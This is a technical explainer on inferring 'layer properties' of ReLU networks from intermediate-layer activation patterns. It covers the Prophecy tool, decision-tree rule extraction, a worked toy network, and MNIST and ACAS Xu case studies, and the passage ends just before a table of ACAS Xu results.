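# Layer properties: grouping a neural network's inputs by their activations at an intermediate layer

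## Neurons, layers and if-then statements about a network

A layer property is an if-then statement about a neural network. The "if" part is a condition on the neurons of one intermediate layer. The "then" part is a statement about the output, for instance that the network classifies the input as a 5. Every input that meets the condition gets that output, so a layer property also defines a group of inputs, which may look quite different from one another.

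*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea. Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu worked at Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames, Hayes Converse at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ankur Taly at Google AI. They presented the paper at a conference on automated software engineering, and much of its vocabulary comes from the study of ordinary programs. Their tool, Prophecy, is part of a NASA project named SafeDNN. *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks* (Gopinath, 2021) describes the project as a search for ways to make systems that contain neural networks safe and interpretable. For years Prophecy was a prototype, and users had to edit its code for each new task. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, released a version that runs from the command line.

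### From an input to a score

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another and passes the result forward to the next layer. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer's computation as f(Ax + b), where x is the incoming list, A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a fixed function called the activation function. Each number in the outgoing list belongs to one neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and its bias, and applies f to the total. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

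The relevant activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without such a function between its layers, a network would compute a single linear formula, however many layers it had. A neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input. A ReLU neuron is on if its activation is above zero and off if it is zero.

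A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is normally the prediction. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities. Gopinath and colleagues left this step out of their analysis because it does not change which class ranks highest.

### A network small enough to run by hand

The 2019 paper explains its definitions using a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two output scores. All biases are zero. The first hidden layer outputs a and b, and the second outputs c and d. The table shows the network's values for two example pairs of x1 and x2.

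| Value | Formula | Input (1, −1) | Input (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 (on) | 1 (on) |
| b | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 (off) | 7 (on) |
| c | ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) |
| d | ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b) | 0 (off) | 0.2 (on) |
| y1, score of class 1 | c − d | 1 | −0.2 |
| y2, score of class 2 | d − c | −1 | 0.2 |

For the input (1, −1), the first neuron computes 1 − (−1) = 2, which is positive, so a = 2. The second computes 1 + (−1) = 0, so b = 0 and the neuron counts as off. In the next layer, 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1 gives c = 1, while −0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = −1 is negative, so the ReLU sets d = 0. The scores are y1 = 1 − 0 = 1 and y2 = 0 − 1 = −1, so the network predicts class 1. The input (4, 3) activates a different set of neurons, and the network predicts class 2.

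Because the biases are all zero, doubling the input to (2, −2) doubles every number in the column and leaves every neuron on or off as before. So infinitely many inputs produce the same list of ons and offs as (1, −1), and in this case the same class.

### Contracts, for programs and for networks

Programmers have long attached if-then statements called contracts to their code. A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For example, a routine that computes square roots might have the precondition that its input is not negative and the postcondition that the result multiplied by itself equals the input.

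The word "contract" is a deliberate comparison with business. Bertrand Meyer coined the phrase "design by contract" in the 1980s while designing the programming language Eiffel, and an introduction from Eiffel illustrates it with an airline ticket. The passenger has to be at Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid fare. In return, the airline has to get the passenger to Chicago. A passenger who arrives late has no claim. Similarly, the square-root contract doesn't specify what happens if the routine is given −4.

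A contract for a neural network has the same form: for every input that meets the precondition, the output meets the postcondition. The postcondition is usually easy to write. For the toy network, "the predicted class is 1" means y1 > y2. Finding a useful precondition is harder.

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software usually start from written requirements and check the code against them. A neural network's weights come from a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples, and often no document states what the network should do with other inputs. Gopinath and colleagues listed this "lack of intent" among their reasons for the work, along with the poor robustness of networks and the difficulty of explaining their predictions. Bollig makes the same point by noting that proving a classifier recognises dogs would first require a mathematical definition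 of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. Some requirements can be stated precisely, such as robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change its class. But robustness around one image does not describe what makes the network classify images as dogs in general.

The 2019 paper therefore reversed the usual order. It started from a trained network and a postcondition, and inferred preconditions from the network itself. In a sense, the network is already a complete description of its own input-output behaviour, but an uninformative one. The paper sought a concise mathematical condition that covers many inputs with the same output.

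A precondition obtained this way describes what the network does, which may differ from what people want it to do. For example, the rule "if these neurons are on, the predicted class is 5" can hold without exception and still cover some images that plainly show a 3. The phrase "likely specifications of the model" in the *Prophecy* paper is therefore best read as referring to the network's actual behavior rather than its intended behavior.

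### Activation patterns as paths through a program

These preconditions are based on a similarity between a ReLU and an if-statement. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), again including Păsăreanu, had used it a year earlier in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* to translate ReLU networks into ordinary programs. Each neuron became a few lines of code that add up the weighted inputs, then return the total if it is above zero and zero otherwise. For any given input, the program takes one of these two branches at every neuron, and the sequence of branches is a path through the program.

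Symbolic execution, a standard technique in program analysis, collects the condition at each branch along a path. Together, these conditions describe exactly the inputs that follow the path. On the toy network, the input (1, −1) switches the first neuron on, which requires x1 − x2 > 0, and leaves the second off, which requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0. These two conditions also determine which neurons in the second layer are on. Along such a path, each ReLU either passes on its total unchanged or outputs zero, so the scores are linear in the inputs: y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2) and y2 = −0.5(x1 − x2). On the path of (4, 3), y1 = 0.4x1 − 0.6x2, and y2 is again the negative of y1.

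An activation pattern specifies which of some chosen neurons are on and which are off, and leaves all others free. (The 2019 paper uses the term "decision pattern".) A pattern that includes every neuron corresponds to one complete path, while a pattern that includes only a few neurons in one layer can fit many complete paths, much as many runs of a program can reach line 40 in different ways and then take the same branch. Gopinath and colleagues proposed in 2019 that different activation patterns capture different behaviours of a network, just as different paths through a program capture different behaviours of the program.

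The analogy has two limits. First, there can be too many patterns to go through one at a time. Four hidden neurons allow at most 16 complete patterns, but 300 neurons allow 2 to the power of 300, a number with 91 digits. Second, two inputs on the same path can get different classes. The 2018 paper used this fact to search an image that the network labelled 3 for a single pixel whose change would alter the label while every neuron stayed on or off as before. Turning one such pixel black changed the network's answer to 8. A pattern therefore gives only the "if" part of an if-then statement. Checking that the output follows requires a verifier, a program that proves such a statement or finds a counterexample.

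Geometrically, each condition in a path, such as x1 − x2 > 0, cuts the space of inputs along a straight line and keeps one side. With more than two inputs, the cut is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Combining these cuts always leaves a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a solid brick does but a doughnut doesn't. For the toy network, the two conditions above leave a wedge that takes up a quarter of the plane, with (1, −1) on its edge. Gopinath and colleagues liked convex regions because existing linear programming solvers handle them efficiently. Convex regions are also easy to picture, at least when there are few inputs.

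### Two test cases: handwritten digits and collision avoidance

MNIST, one of two applications that recur throughout this literature, is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits were written largely by American census employees and high school students. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives 784 numbers and assigns the image to one of ten classes. The 2019 paper used one MNIST network with ten layers of ten ReLU neurons, simple enough for proofs, and another with eight hidden layers and an accuracy of 99.43 percent. MNIST has been an easy recognition problem for years, but it is useful here because anyone can look at a group of digits and judge whether they have something in common.

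ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, related to a system for airliners. It watches for a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

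The developers introduced neural networks to compress the system's original logic, a table with a score for each advisory in each of millions of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that even a thinned-out version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, whereas a network could approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. To speed up the calculation, the developers then replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex*, two of the system's seven inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select which network to use. That network receives the other five: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen,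 the reverse of the usual convention for classifiers.

In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues analysed network 1_1, one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Under the numbering in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), this network is used when two aircraft are at the same altitude and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

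People can write preconditions for ACAS Xu by hand because its inputs are physical quantities. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, one of the networks advises a strong right turn. Hand-written contracts like this made ACAS Xu a standard benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams were still running their verifiers on it. Nobody has a comparable list for MNIST, because no one can say what makes an image a 5 in terms of its 784 pixel values.

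Even for ACAS Xu, a contract covers only one advisory at one moment, so it doesn't show that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart. The 2022 paper examined this by modelling the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, and found that the neural network compression of the early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe.

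## What a layer property is and which inputs it groups

Take a trained network F, a postcondition P and an activation pattern s over the neurons of one hidden layer. Write s(X) when the input X meets the pattern. Then s is a layer property for P if

for all inputs X: s(X) ⟹ P(F(X)).

The rule is one-way, so an input that does not meet the pattern may still satisfy P. "All inputs" means every list of numbers the network could receive. For MNIST, that includes images of static as well as digits, so a single static image that meets the pattern but gets the wrong class refutes the rule.

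Neurons outside the pattern are free to be on or off. Gopinath and colleagues call them "don't care" neurons. In the toy network, the pattern "c on, d off" leaves both first-layer neurons, a and b, free.

The simplest conditions to put on a neuron are that it is on or off. In the 2025 version of Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues also allow a pattern to compare a neuron's activation with any threshold, for example by requiring an output of at least 0.7. The definition otherwise stays the same.

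### Minimal patterns and support

Adding a neuron to a layer property's pattern either shrinks the group of inputs or leaves it unchanged, so every remaining input still satisfies P. Removing a neuron may let in an input that doesn't satisfy P. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns, from which no neuron can be removed without losing the guarantee. Leaving out unnecessary neurons lets a pattern cover more inputs.

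The paper's example of a layer property, "c on, d off" for class 1, is not minimal. If c is on, then 0.5a exceeds 0.2b, so −0.5a + 0.1b is negative and d is off. "c on" alone therefore guarantees class 1. This shorter property is minimal, because removing its only condition would include every input, and the input (4, 3) gets class 2.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which deals with patterns across several layers, points out that one class can have several minimal patterns. In the toy network, "a on, b off" is another minimal pattern for class 1. Freeing b would let in (4, 3), and freeing a would let in (−1, 0), for which the two scores tie. The pattern is minimal even though it fixes two neurons and "c on" fixes only one, and it covers a smaller region than "c on" does. Redundant conditions reduce coverage in larger networks too. In one slice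 of the ACAS Xu inputs, where the right advisory is "weak left", Geng and colleagues raised the share of the region that a pattern covered from 26.36 to 32.43 percent by freeing neurons it did not need.

The support of a pattern is the total probability, under a stated distribution, of the inputs that meet it. When no distribution is stated, researchers instead count the inputs in a dataset that meet the pattern. Support differs from volume, since a group can fill a large part of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images and contain hardly any digits. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora, 2020) therefore reports both the number of training points in a region and the volume of a box that fits inside it.

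Support also shows which rules are empty. No input to the toy network turns c and d on together, so the pattern "both on" is a layer property for class 1 and also for class 2. Both statements are true but useless because the pattern has zero support.

For a large network, a proof over all inputs may be out of reach. Gopinath and colleagues therefore allow a weaker, probabilistic form, in which P has to hold with probability at least t among the inputs that meet s:

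Pr( P(F(X)) given s(X) ) ≥ t.

Unlike the strict definition, this one depends on where the inputs come from. A rule that reaches t = 0.98 on clean scans of digits might not reach it on photographs of digits. Whether a rule reaches t also has to be tested on data that wasn't used to find the rule. All 917 training images that met one rule in the 2025 paper were images of a 2 that the network classified correctly. On held-out images, the rule's precision was 94.66 percent, which is enough for t = 0.9 but not for t = 0.95.

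### Input properties and Theorem 1

An input property is also a pattern that implies P, but for each neuron it fixes, it must also fix every neuron that feeds into that one, directly or through other layers. The pattern "a on, b off" qualifies because only the inputs feed into the first layer. The pattern "c on" does not, because a and b feed into c and the pattern does not fix them.

The reward for fixing so much is a simple shape. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper states that the inputs meeting such a pattern always form a convex region, which one linear inequality per neuron describes exactly:

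w · X + v > 0 for each neuron that is on, and w · X + v ≤ 0 for each neuron that is off.

Here w is a list of weights and v is a constant. Both differ between neurons and are computed from the network's weights and biases. For first-layer neurons, the statement is the definition of a ReLU. The theorem extends it to deeper layers, where a neuron's total depends on other ReLUs.

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose the claim holds for all earlier neurons in the pattern. The next neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons that feed into it, and the pattern fixes whether each of those is on or off. A neuron that is off contributes zero, while one that is on contributes its total unchanged, and by assumption that total is a linear formula in the inputs. A weighted sum of linear formulas is linear, so the next neuron computes ReLU(w · X + v) for some w and v. Requiring it to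 be on or off therefore adds one linear inequality on the inputs. The same argument applies to each later layer, and a region defined only by linear inequalities is convex.

Theorem 1 describes the shape of the region but does not guarantee that all of it gets one class. Dingliwal and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts diabetes from nine measurements, with 22 hidden neurons in two layers. They took one input from each of the 127 complete patterns that occurred in the training data. In 53 of the 127 cases, fixing all 22 neurons was not enough to guarantee the predicted class, because the boundary between the classes ran through the region. Gopinath and colleagues handle such cases by adding the postcondition P to the pattern as a constraint. The scores are linear inside a complete pattern, so a postcondition such as "class 1 scores higher than class 2" is one more linear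 constraint. The result is always an input property, and any single input that satisfies P can serve as the starting point.

But these regions tend to hold very few inputs. For the digit 4 on the smaller MNIST network, the 2019 paper lists two input properties that each fix 21 neurons in the first three layers. One covers 97 images and the other 10. A layer property for the same digit fixes seven neurons of the sixth layer and covers 3,078 images.

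### A layer property as a union of input properties

Theorem 1 does not apply to a pattern that does not fix the earlier neurons, but Proposition 2 of the same paper shows that a layer property is a union of input properties. A layer property s becomes an input property when we add an on/off state for every neuron that feeds into the ones it constrains. The longer pattern still guarantees P because it only narrows the group, and its region is convex because it fixes every neuron upstream. Each input produces exactly one combination of these added states, so the regions for different combinations never overlap, and together they contain exactly the inputs that satisfy s.

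With k earlier neurons there are 2^k combinations, which is about 1.6 × 10^60 for the fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network, where k is 200. Most combinations contain no inputs because their inequalities contradict one another. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the average number of patterns that occur in a randomly initialised network is far smaller. Their rule of thumb is at most n^m / m! for n neurons and m inputs, which is 2.7 billion for 200 neurons and five inputs. When they trained networks on MNIST and counted regions in flat cross-sections of the input space, the counts stayed close to their values at initialisation. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 7,000 regions for networks of depth 4 and width 128, against a theoretical upper bound of 4.36 × 10^15.

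Even so, a layer property can gather many pieces. Gopinath and colleagues found one pattern at layer 5 for the advisory "clear of conflict" that 109,417 of their 384,221 ACAS Xu inputs met, or 28 percent, though they could prove only a stricter version of it. From the inputs that met the original pattern, they extracted distinct patterns reaching back to the first layer, corresponding to 5,532 of the inputs, and proved the resulting 3,600 input properties, or about one and a half inputs per property.

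How many input properties a layer property groups together depends on the layer. At the first layer, layer properties and input properties coincide, because there are no earlier layers to leave unconstrained. Very close to the output, one layer property may cover all the input properties for a class. Gopinath and colleagues consider this uninteresting, and such a property does little more than restate the network's prediction.

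### Two groups in the toy network

Under the pattern "c on, d off", the scores are y1 = c and y2 = −c. Since c is positive, y1 is higher and the class is 1. There are four combinations of a and b being on or off. For c to be on, 0.5a must exceed 0.2b, which is impossible when a is off, so only the two combinations with a on can meet the pattern.

- **a on, b off.** Here c = 0.5a, which is positive without any further condition. The piece is the same wedge that the path of (1, −1) marks out, with x2 < x1 and x2 ≤ −x1.
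- **a on, b on.** Here c is on if 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.2(x1 + x2) > 0, which simplifies to x2 < (3/7)x1. Because b is on, x2 must also be greater than −x1.

Each piece is a convex wedge, as Theorem 1 requires. The pieces are adjacent, and their union is the set of inputs with x2 < x1 and x2 < (3/7)x1. The union happens to be convex too, since two linear inequalities define it. It also contains every input that gets class 1, so the second layer of this tiny network is too close to the output to be informative.

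The pattern "c off, d off" makes both scores zero, so it is a layer property for the postcondition y1 = y2. Its inputs again form two pieces. If a and b are both off, c and d receive only zeros and stay off, so the group includes the whole wedge x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 on the left of the plane. If a and b are both on, c and d stay off only when a is between 0.2b and 0.4b, which gives a thin sliver on the right where x2 is between (3/7)x1 and (2/3)x1. The next table shows one input from each piece and the point halfway between them.

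| Value | Input (−1, 0) | Input (1, 0.5) | Midpoint (0, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 (off) | 0.5 (on) | 0 (off) |
| b | 0 (off) | 1.5 (on) | 0.25 (on) |
| c | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 (off) |
| d | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0.025 (on) |
| y1 | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
| y2 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The two outer inputs meet the pattern. Their midpoint turns d on and gets class 2, so the group is not convex.

These exact ties occur because the toy network has no biases, but groups of this shape are normal. Hanin and Rolnick call the boundary between on and off for a later neuron a "bent hyperplane". It can bend only where an earlier neuron switches. The boundary for c follows the line x2 = (3/7)x1 from the right to the origin, where a and b both switch, and then turns to follow x2 = x1. Neuron c is on in the convex region inside the bend and off in the non-convex region outside it.

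### Why inputs that are far apart end up together

Of the inputs (−1, 0) and (1, 0.5), one leaves a and b off and the other turns both on, yet c and d come out the same. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) compares this to folding a sheet of paper. Its example function replaces x1 and x2 with their absolute values, so it sends (3, 2), (−3, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2) to the same point, as if the plane were folded along both axes until the four quadrants lay on top of each other. A network can do this with ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Anything that later layers compute from the folded plane applies to all four quadrants, and each further layer can fold the result again.

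A layer property is a weaker condition than a perfect fold. The inputs it groups must produce the same on/off pattern across the named neurons, but their activation values may differ.

*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures folding by moving in a straight line from one input to another and counting how many neurons differ from their state at the start. With one hidden layer, the count can never fall, because a straight line crosses each neuron's boundary at most once. With two or more layers, a neuron can switch on and then off again. In the toy network, this happens on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5). Neurons b and d turn on, then a turns on, then d turns off, so the count goes from 0 to 2, to 3 and back to 2. The measure is one minus the ratio of the highest count to the total number of switches, which here is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.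 A value of zero means no folding along that line.

On MNIST, Lewandowski and colleagues found folding on about 35 percent of the lines between images of different digits in a network with two layers of 30 neurons, and on 97 percent in a network with two layers of 300. The amount of folding per line barely changed. These figures cover all hidden neurons together and do not count layer properties, but they show that folding is common in trained networks, not just in hand-built examples.

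### Same pattern, same output, same meaning

The inputs in a group share a pattern by construction, and anyone can check this by running the network on them. If the layer property has been proved, they also share an output in the sense that they all satisfy P, though their scores may differ, as they do for (1, −1) and (2, −2). Inputs with the same output often have different patterns. Gopinath and colleagues, for example, extracted 834 patterns for "clear of conflict" at layer 5 of the ACAS Xu network.

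Neither fact implies that the inputs share a meaningful feature, such as a closed loop or a slanted stroke. Gopinath and colleagues had reason to hope they would, since networks extract features layer by layer and a pattern at a later layer might capture one. But this is a hypothesis about trained networks, and the definition does not depend on it.

Inputs with nearly the same activations at a layer can still look very different to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image. This is a much stricter requirement than matching which of a few neurons are on. The network gave the adjusted noise the same class as the natural image. The researchers repeated this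 for ten image-recognition networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For images matched at the latest layers, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise.

These images are synthetic, and the photographs or digits in a group may still have something recognisable in common. But the experiment shows that a shared pattern and a shared output are not enough to infer a shared meaning. Feather and colleagues also found that the images people failed to recognise were largely the ones other networks failed to recognise, so part of what such inputs share is specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. In that study, images matched to a late layer of a single network were again unrecognisable, while images matched to several networks at once could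 look natural.

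## Learning layer properties from data

A layer has far too many activation patterns to test one by one, so Gopinath and colleagues used data to narrow the search for layer properties. They ran the network on many inputs, recorded one layer's activations, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from those activations. Each path through the tree gives a candidate property, which still needs a proof or a statistical test.

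### From a dataset to a list of rules

A decision tree works like a flowchart. Each node tests one neuron, each result leads to another node or to an end point called a leaf, and each leaf holds a prediction. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose a postcondition, such as "the predicted class is 5", one layer of the network, and a dataset.
2. Run the network on every input and record which neurons in the layer are on.
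3. Label each input True if its output satisfies the postcondition and False if it doesn't.
4. Grow a decision tree that predicts these labels from the on/off states.
5. Follow each path from the root, the node at the top, to a leaf that predicts True. The tests along the path make up an activation pattern, and every neuron that the path skips remains free.
6. Throw out any path that at least one False input also follows. The remaining paths are pure rules.
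7. Rank the pure rules by support, then test them on data that played no part in the earlier steps or pass them to a verifier.

The algorithm grows the tree greedily, starting with all inputs in one group. It tries every neuron and splits the group by the one that best separates True from False. It then does the same within each new group and never revisits an earlier split. Because the most informative neurons come first, a path can reach a uniform group after only a few tests, without constraining the layer's other neurons.

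When the postcondition concerns the predicted class, the labels can be the classes. A single tree then yields rules for all ten digits or all five advisories, whereas True/False labels would require a separate tree for each class. The method is also fast, taking Gopinath and colleagues an average of 45 seconds per layer for 384,221 inputs to the ACAS Xu network.

### Five inputs to the toy network

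The 2019 paper illustrates the method with five inputs to the toy network. The example uses the first hidden layer, and the postcondition is that the network predicts class 1.

| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | True |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | True |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | False |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | False |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | True |

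The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both turn a and b on, but the network puts (1, 0) in class 1 and (4, 3) in class 2. No test of on/off states in this layer can separate them, so they end up in the same leaf in any tree. That leaf is mixed, so step 6 removes it, and the method finds no rule that covers (1, 0).

The paper's tree yields the rule "a on, b off" for class 1, which is a true layer property with a support of two. Paths that end in a False leaf also yield rules. Here the path "a off" ends in a False leaf that holds only the input (0, 1), and it gives the rule that inputs with a off never get class 1. This rule is also true in general, because c cannot be on when a is off.

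A tree produces "a on, b off" only if it tests a before b. If it tests b first, the branch with b off contains only True inputs, so the path ends there and the rule is simply "b off". The usual splitting measures pick b. Gini impurity, for example, is the chance that two random draws from a group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0.48 for the five inputs together. Splitting by a lowers the average to 0.30, while splitting by b lowers it to 0.27.

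But "b off" also covers (−1, 0), whose scores tie, so it is not a layer property for class 1. None of the five inputs is a counterexample. If we add (−1, 0) as a sixth row with the label False, the average impurity becomes 0.25 for a split by a and 0.44 for a split by b. The tree then tests a first and produces the paper's rule, which is true.

The example also shows that support can't replace proof. "b off" is false even though its support is two, higher than the support of one for "a off", which is true.

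### Labels other than the predicted class

In the 2025 version of Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues offer four kinds of label:

- the class that the network predicts
- whether the prediction is correct
- the class if the prediction is correct, and a special value, 1000, if it is wrong
- any label that the user supplies

With user-supplied labels, the method also works for networks that are not ordinary classifiers. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so Gopinath and colleagues worked out the advisory for each input outside the tool and supplied it as the label. For a network that estimates the noise of an aircraft wing section, they labelled each input by whether the estimate was within 0.192 of the correct value. That margin was the network's mean error on its training data.

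A verifier can check whether a rule guarantees a predicted class, because the network alone determines the class of any input. If the rule's labels involve correctness, the verifier would also need the right answer for every possible input in the region, which nobody has.

### From on/off states to thresholds

Prophecy learns the threshold conditions that the 2025 tool allows by recording the neurons' values instead of their on/off states. A node then tests whether a neuron's value is above or below a threshold that the algorithm picks from the data. Some thresholds in the published rules are negative, which is possible because the tool can record a neuron's value before the ReLU is applied.

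On the toy network, thresholds can separate the two inputs that on/off states could not. Both have a = 1, but b is 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3). A cut halfway between, at b = 4, puts them in different leaves and gives the rule "a on, b on, b at most 4" for class 1. This rule is pure but false, because the input (2, 1.5) meets it, with a = 0.5 and b = 3.5, and gets class 2.

When a and b are both on, the network predicts class 1 exactly when b is less than 2.5a. The tree tests one neuron at a time against a threshold, so it can only approximate this sloping boundary with a series of steps. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues mentioned conditions that combine several neurons as a possible extension, but the 2025 tool still compares each neuron with a fixed number.

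Thresholds also make the purity filter less useful. Many inputs can share an on/off pattern, but two inputs rarely have exactly the same activation values, so a tree with thresholds can usually keep splitting until every leaf is pure. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) used code adapted from Prophecy and report in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* that all the leaves in their trees were pure, so the filter removed none of them. A leaf with a single input is always pure, so purity means little unless the support is large.

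### Three rules from an MNIST network

The *Prophecy* paper gives three example rules for a small MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Each label gives both the input's class and whether the network classifies it correctly, so "digit 2" means a correctly classified 2.

| Label | Layer | Conditions | Support | Training recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
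| Digit 2 | 32 neurons | 15, on/off | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Digit 5 | 10 neurons | 12, thresholds | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassified | 32 neurons | 7, thresholds | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

All three rules have 100 percent precision on the training data because Prophecy keeps only pure rules, so this figure is a poor guide to precision on new images. The rule for digit 2 covers 917 training images without an exception. If someone had written the rule down in advance and found no exceptions in 917 new images, the true exception rate would be below about 3/917, or 0.33 percent, with 95 percent confidence. On held-out images the rate was 5.34 percent, 16 times that bound. The algorithm selected the rule because it had no exceptions among the 917 training images, so those images could not also test it.

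The rule for misclassified images is based on much less data. Its support and recall imply that the network misclassified only about 107 training images, 54 of which meet the rule. Prophecy has an option to balance the classes in the training data, which can help with such rare labels.

A single rule often covers only part of a class. For digit 2, for example, the recall was 18.44 percent. Formica and colleagues therefore joined several rules from one tree with "or". Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so rules from the same tree never overlap, and the recall of the joined rule is the sum of their recalls.

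They tested this on an MNIST network with 14 labels, namely the ten digits and four groups of digits. The best rule for each label had an average held-out recall of 59.55 percent and precision of 99.72 percent. Joining the ten best rules raised recall to 85.31 percent and lowered precision to 98.83 percent. For digit 7, recall rose from 51.17 to 82.30 percent while precision fell from 100 to 98.14 percent.

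The loss of precision can be larger. Formica and colleagues also used networks that classify microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. For one type on one of these networks, joining ten rules raised recall by about two points but cut precision from 99.57 to 93.51 percent.

Joined rules are also long. On the MNIST network, the best single rule had about 20 conditions on average, and the ten joined rules had just under 200 in total. Adding rules until they covered 95 percent of the training images with a given label took about 780 conditions. A joined rule is a list of alternative patterns, which is much harder to read than one pattern.

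### Iterative relaxation for input properties

For input properties, Gopinath and colleagues used a slower method called iterative relaxation. It starts with one input that satisfies the postcondition and that input's complete on/off pattern. A verifier checks whether this pattern guarantees the postcondition. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds the postcondition as a constraint and stops. If it does, the algorithm removes the constraints on neurons one layer at a time, starting with the last hidden layer and calling the verifier after each, until the remaining pattern no longer guarantees the postcondition. It then restores the constraints on the last layer it relaxed and tries to remove them one neuron at a time, keeping only those needed for the guarantee. For the input (1, −1) to the toy network, it can remove the constraints on c and d but not on a or b, so it returns "a on, b off". With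 n layers and at most m neurons per layer, the method needs at most n + m verifier calls. That is at most 20 calls for the MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, which has 2^100 conceivable complete patterns. But a single call can take hours on a network the size of ACAS Xu, and the method produces just one rule, built around one input. The tree method needs no verifier until it has a ranked list of candidates.

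### Choosing a layer

The user chooses the layer. Gopinath and colleagues typically use dense layers close to the output because they think these contain most of the logic behind a decision. In a dense layer, each neuron receives the activations of all neurons in the previous layer. Prophecy can also run on every dense layer in turn.

Very close to the output, good rules are easy to find but reveal little, as with "c on" in the toy network. The MNIST rule for digit 5 has the same weakness because it uses the last layer, whose ten neurons hold the class scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine scores. For eight of them the limit is 1,778.3 or lower, so any input that meets the rule scores higher on 5 than on those eight digits. Only the score for 9, with a limit of 2,664, could be higher. This accounts for much of the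 rule's high precision, but it does not help explain how the network recognises a 5.

Choosing the layer by recall favours such rules. In a replication study, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) examined the last hidden layer and the class scores of an MNIST network, and kept the rule with the highest training recall for each label. For six of the ten digits, that rule begins with a threshold on the digit's own score. The 2026 paper suggests building rules at every layer and selecting the layer whose rules have the highest recall, which would probably strengthen this tendency.

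Even with direct access to the scores, those six rules had held-out recalls ranging from 61.63 percent for digit 8 to 90.17 percent for digit 1. A prediction depends on which score is highest, and fixed thresholds on individual scores cannot fully express that comparison, just as they could not express "b is less than 2.5a" in the toy network.

An early layer tends to have the opposite problem, because different-looking inputs of one class still have quite different activations there. Rules at such a layer often fix more neurons and cover fewer inputs. For digit 6 on the smaller MNIST network, the 2019 paper lists a layer 1 pattern that fixes all ten neurons and covers 3,904 images, and a layer 7 pattern that fixes six neurons and covers 5,145.

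The ACAS Xu results show that this tendency has exceptions. The next table gives, for each of five layers, the number of patterns the trees produced for "clear of conflict" and the largest support of any one of those patterns. The last column gives the largest support of any "weak left" pattern.

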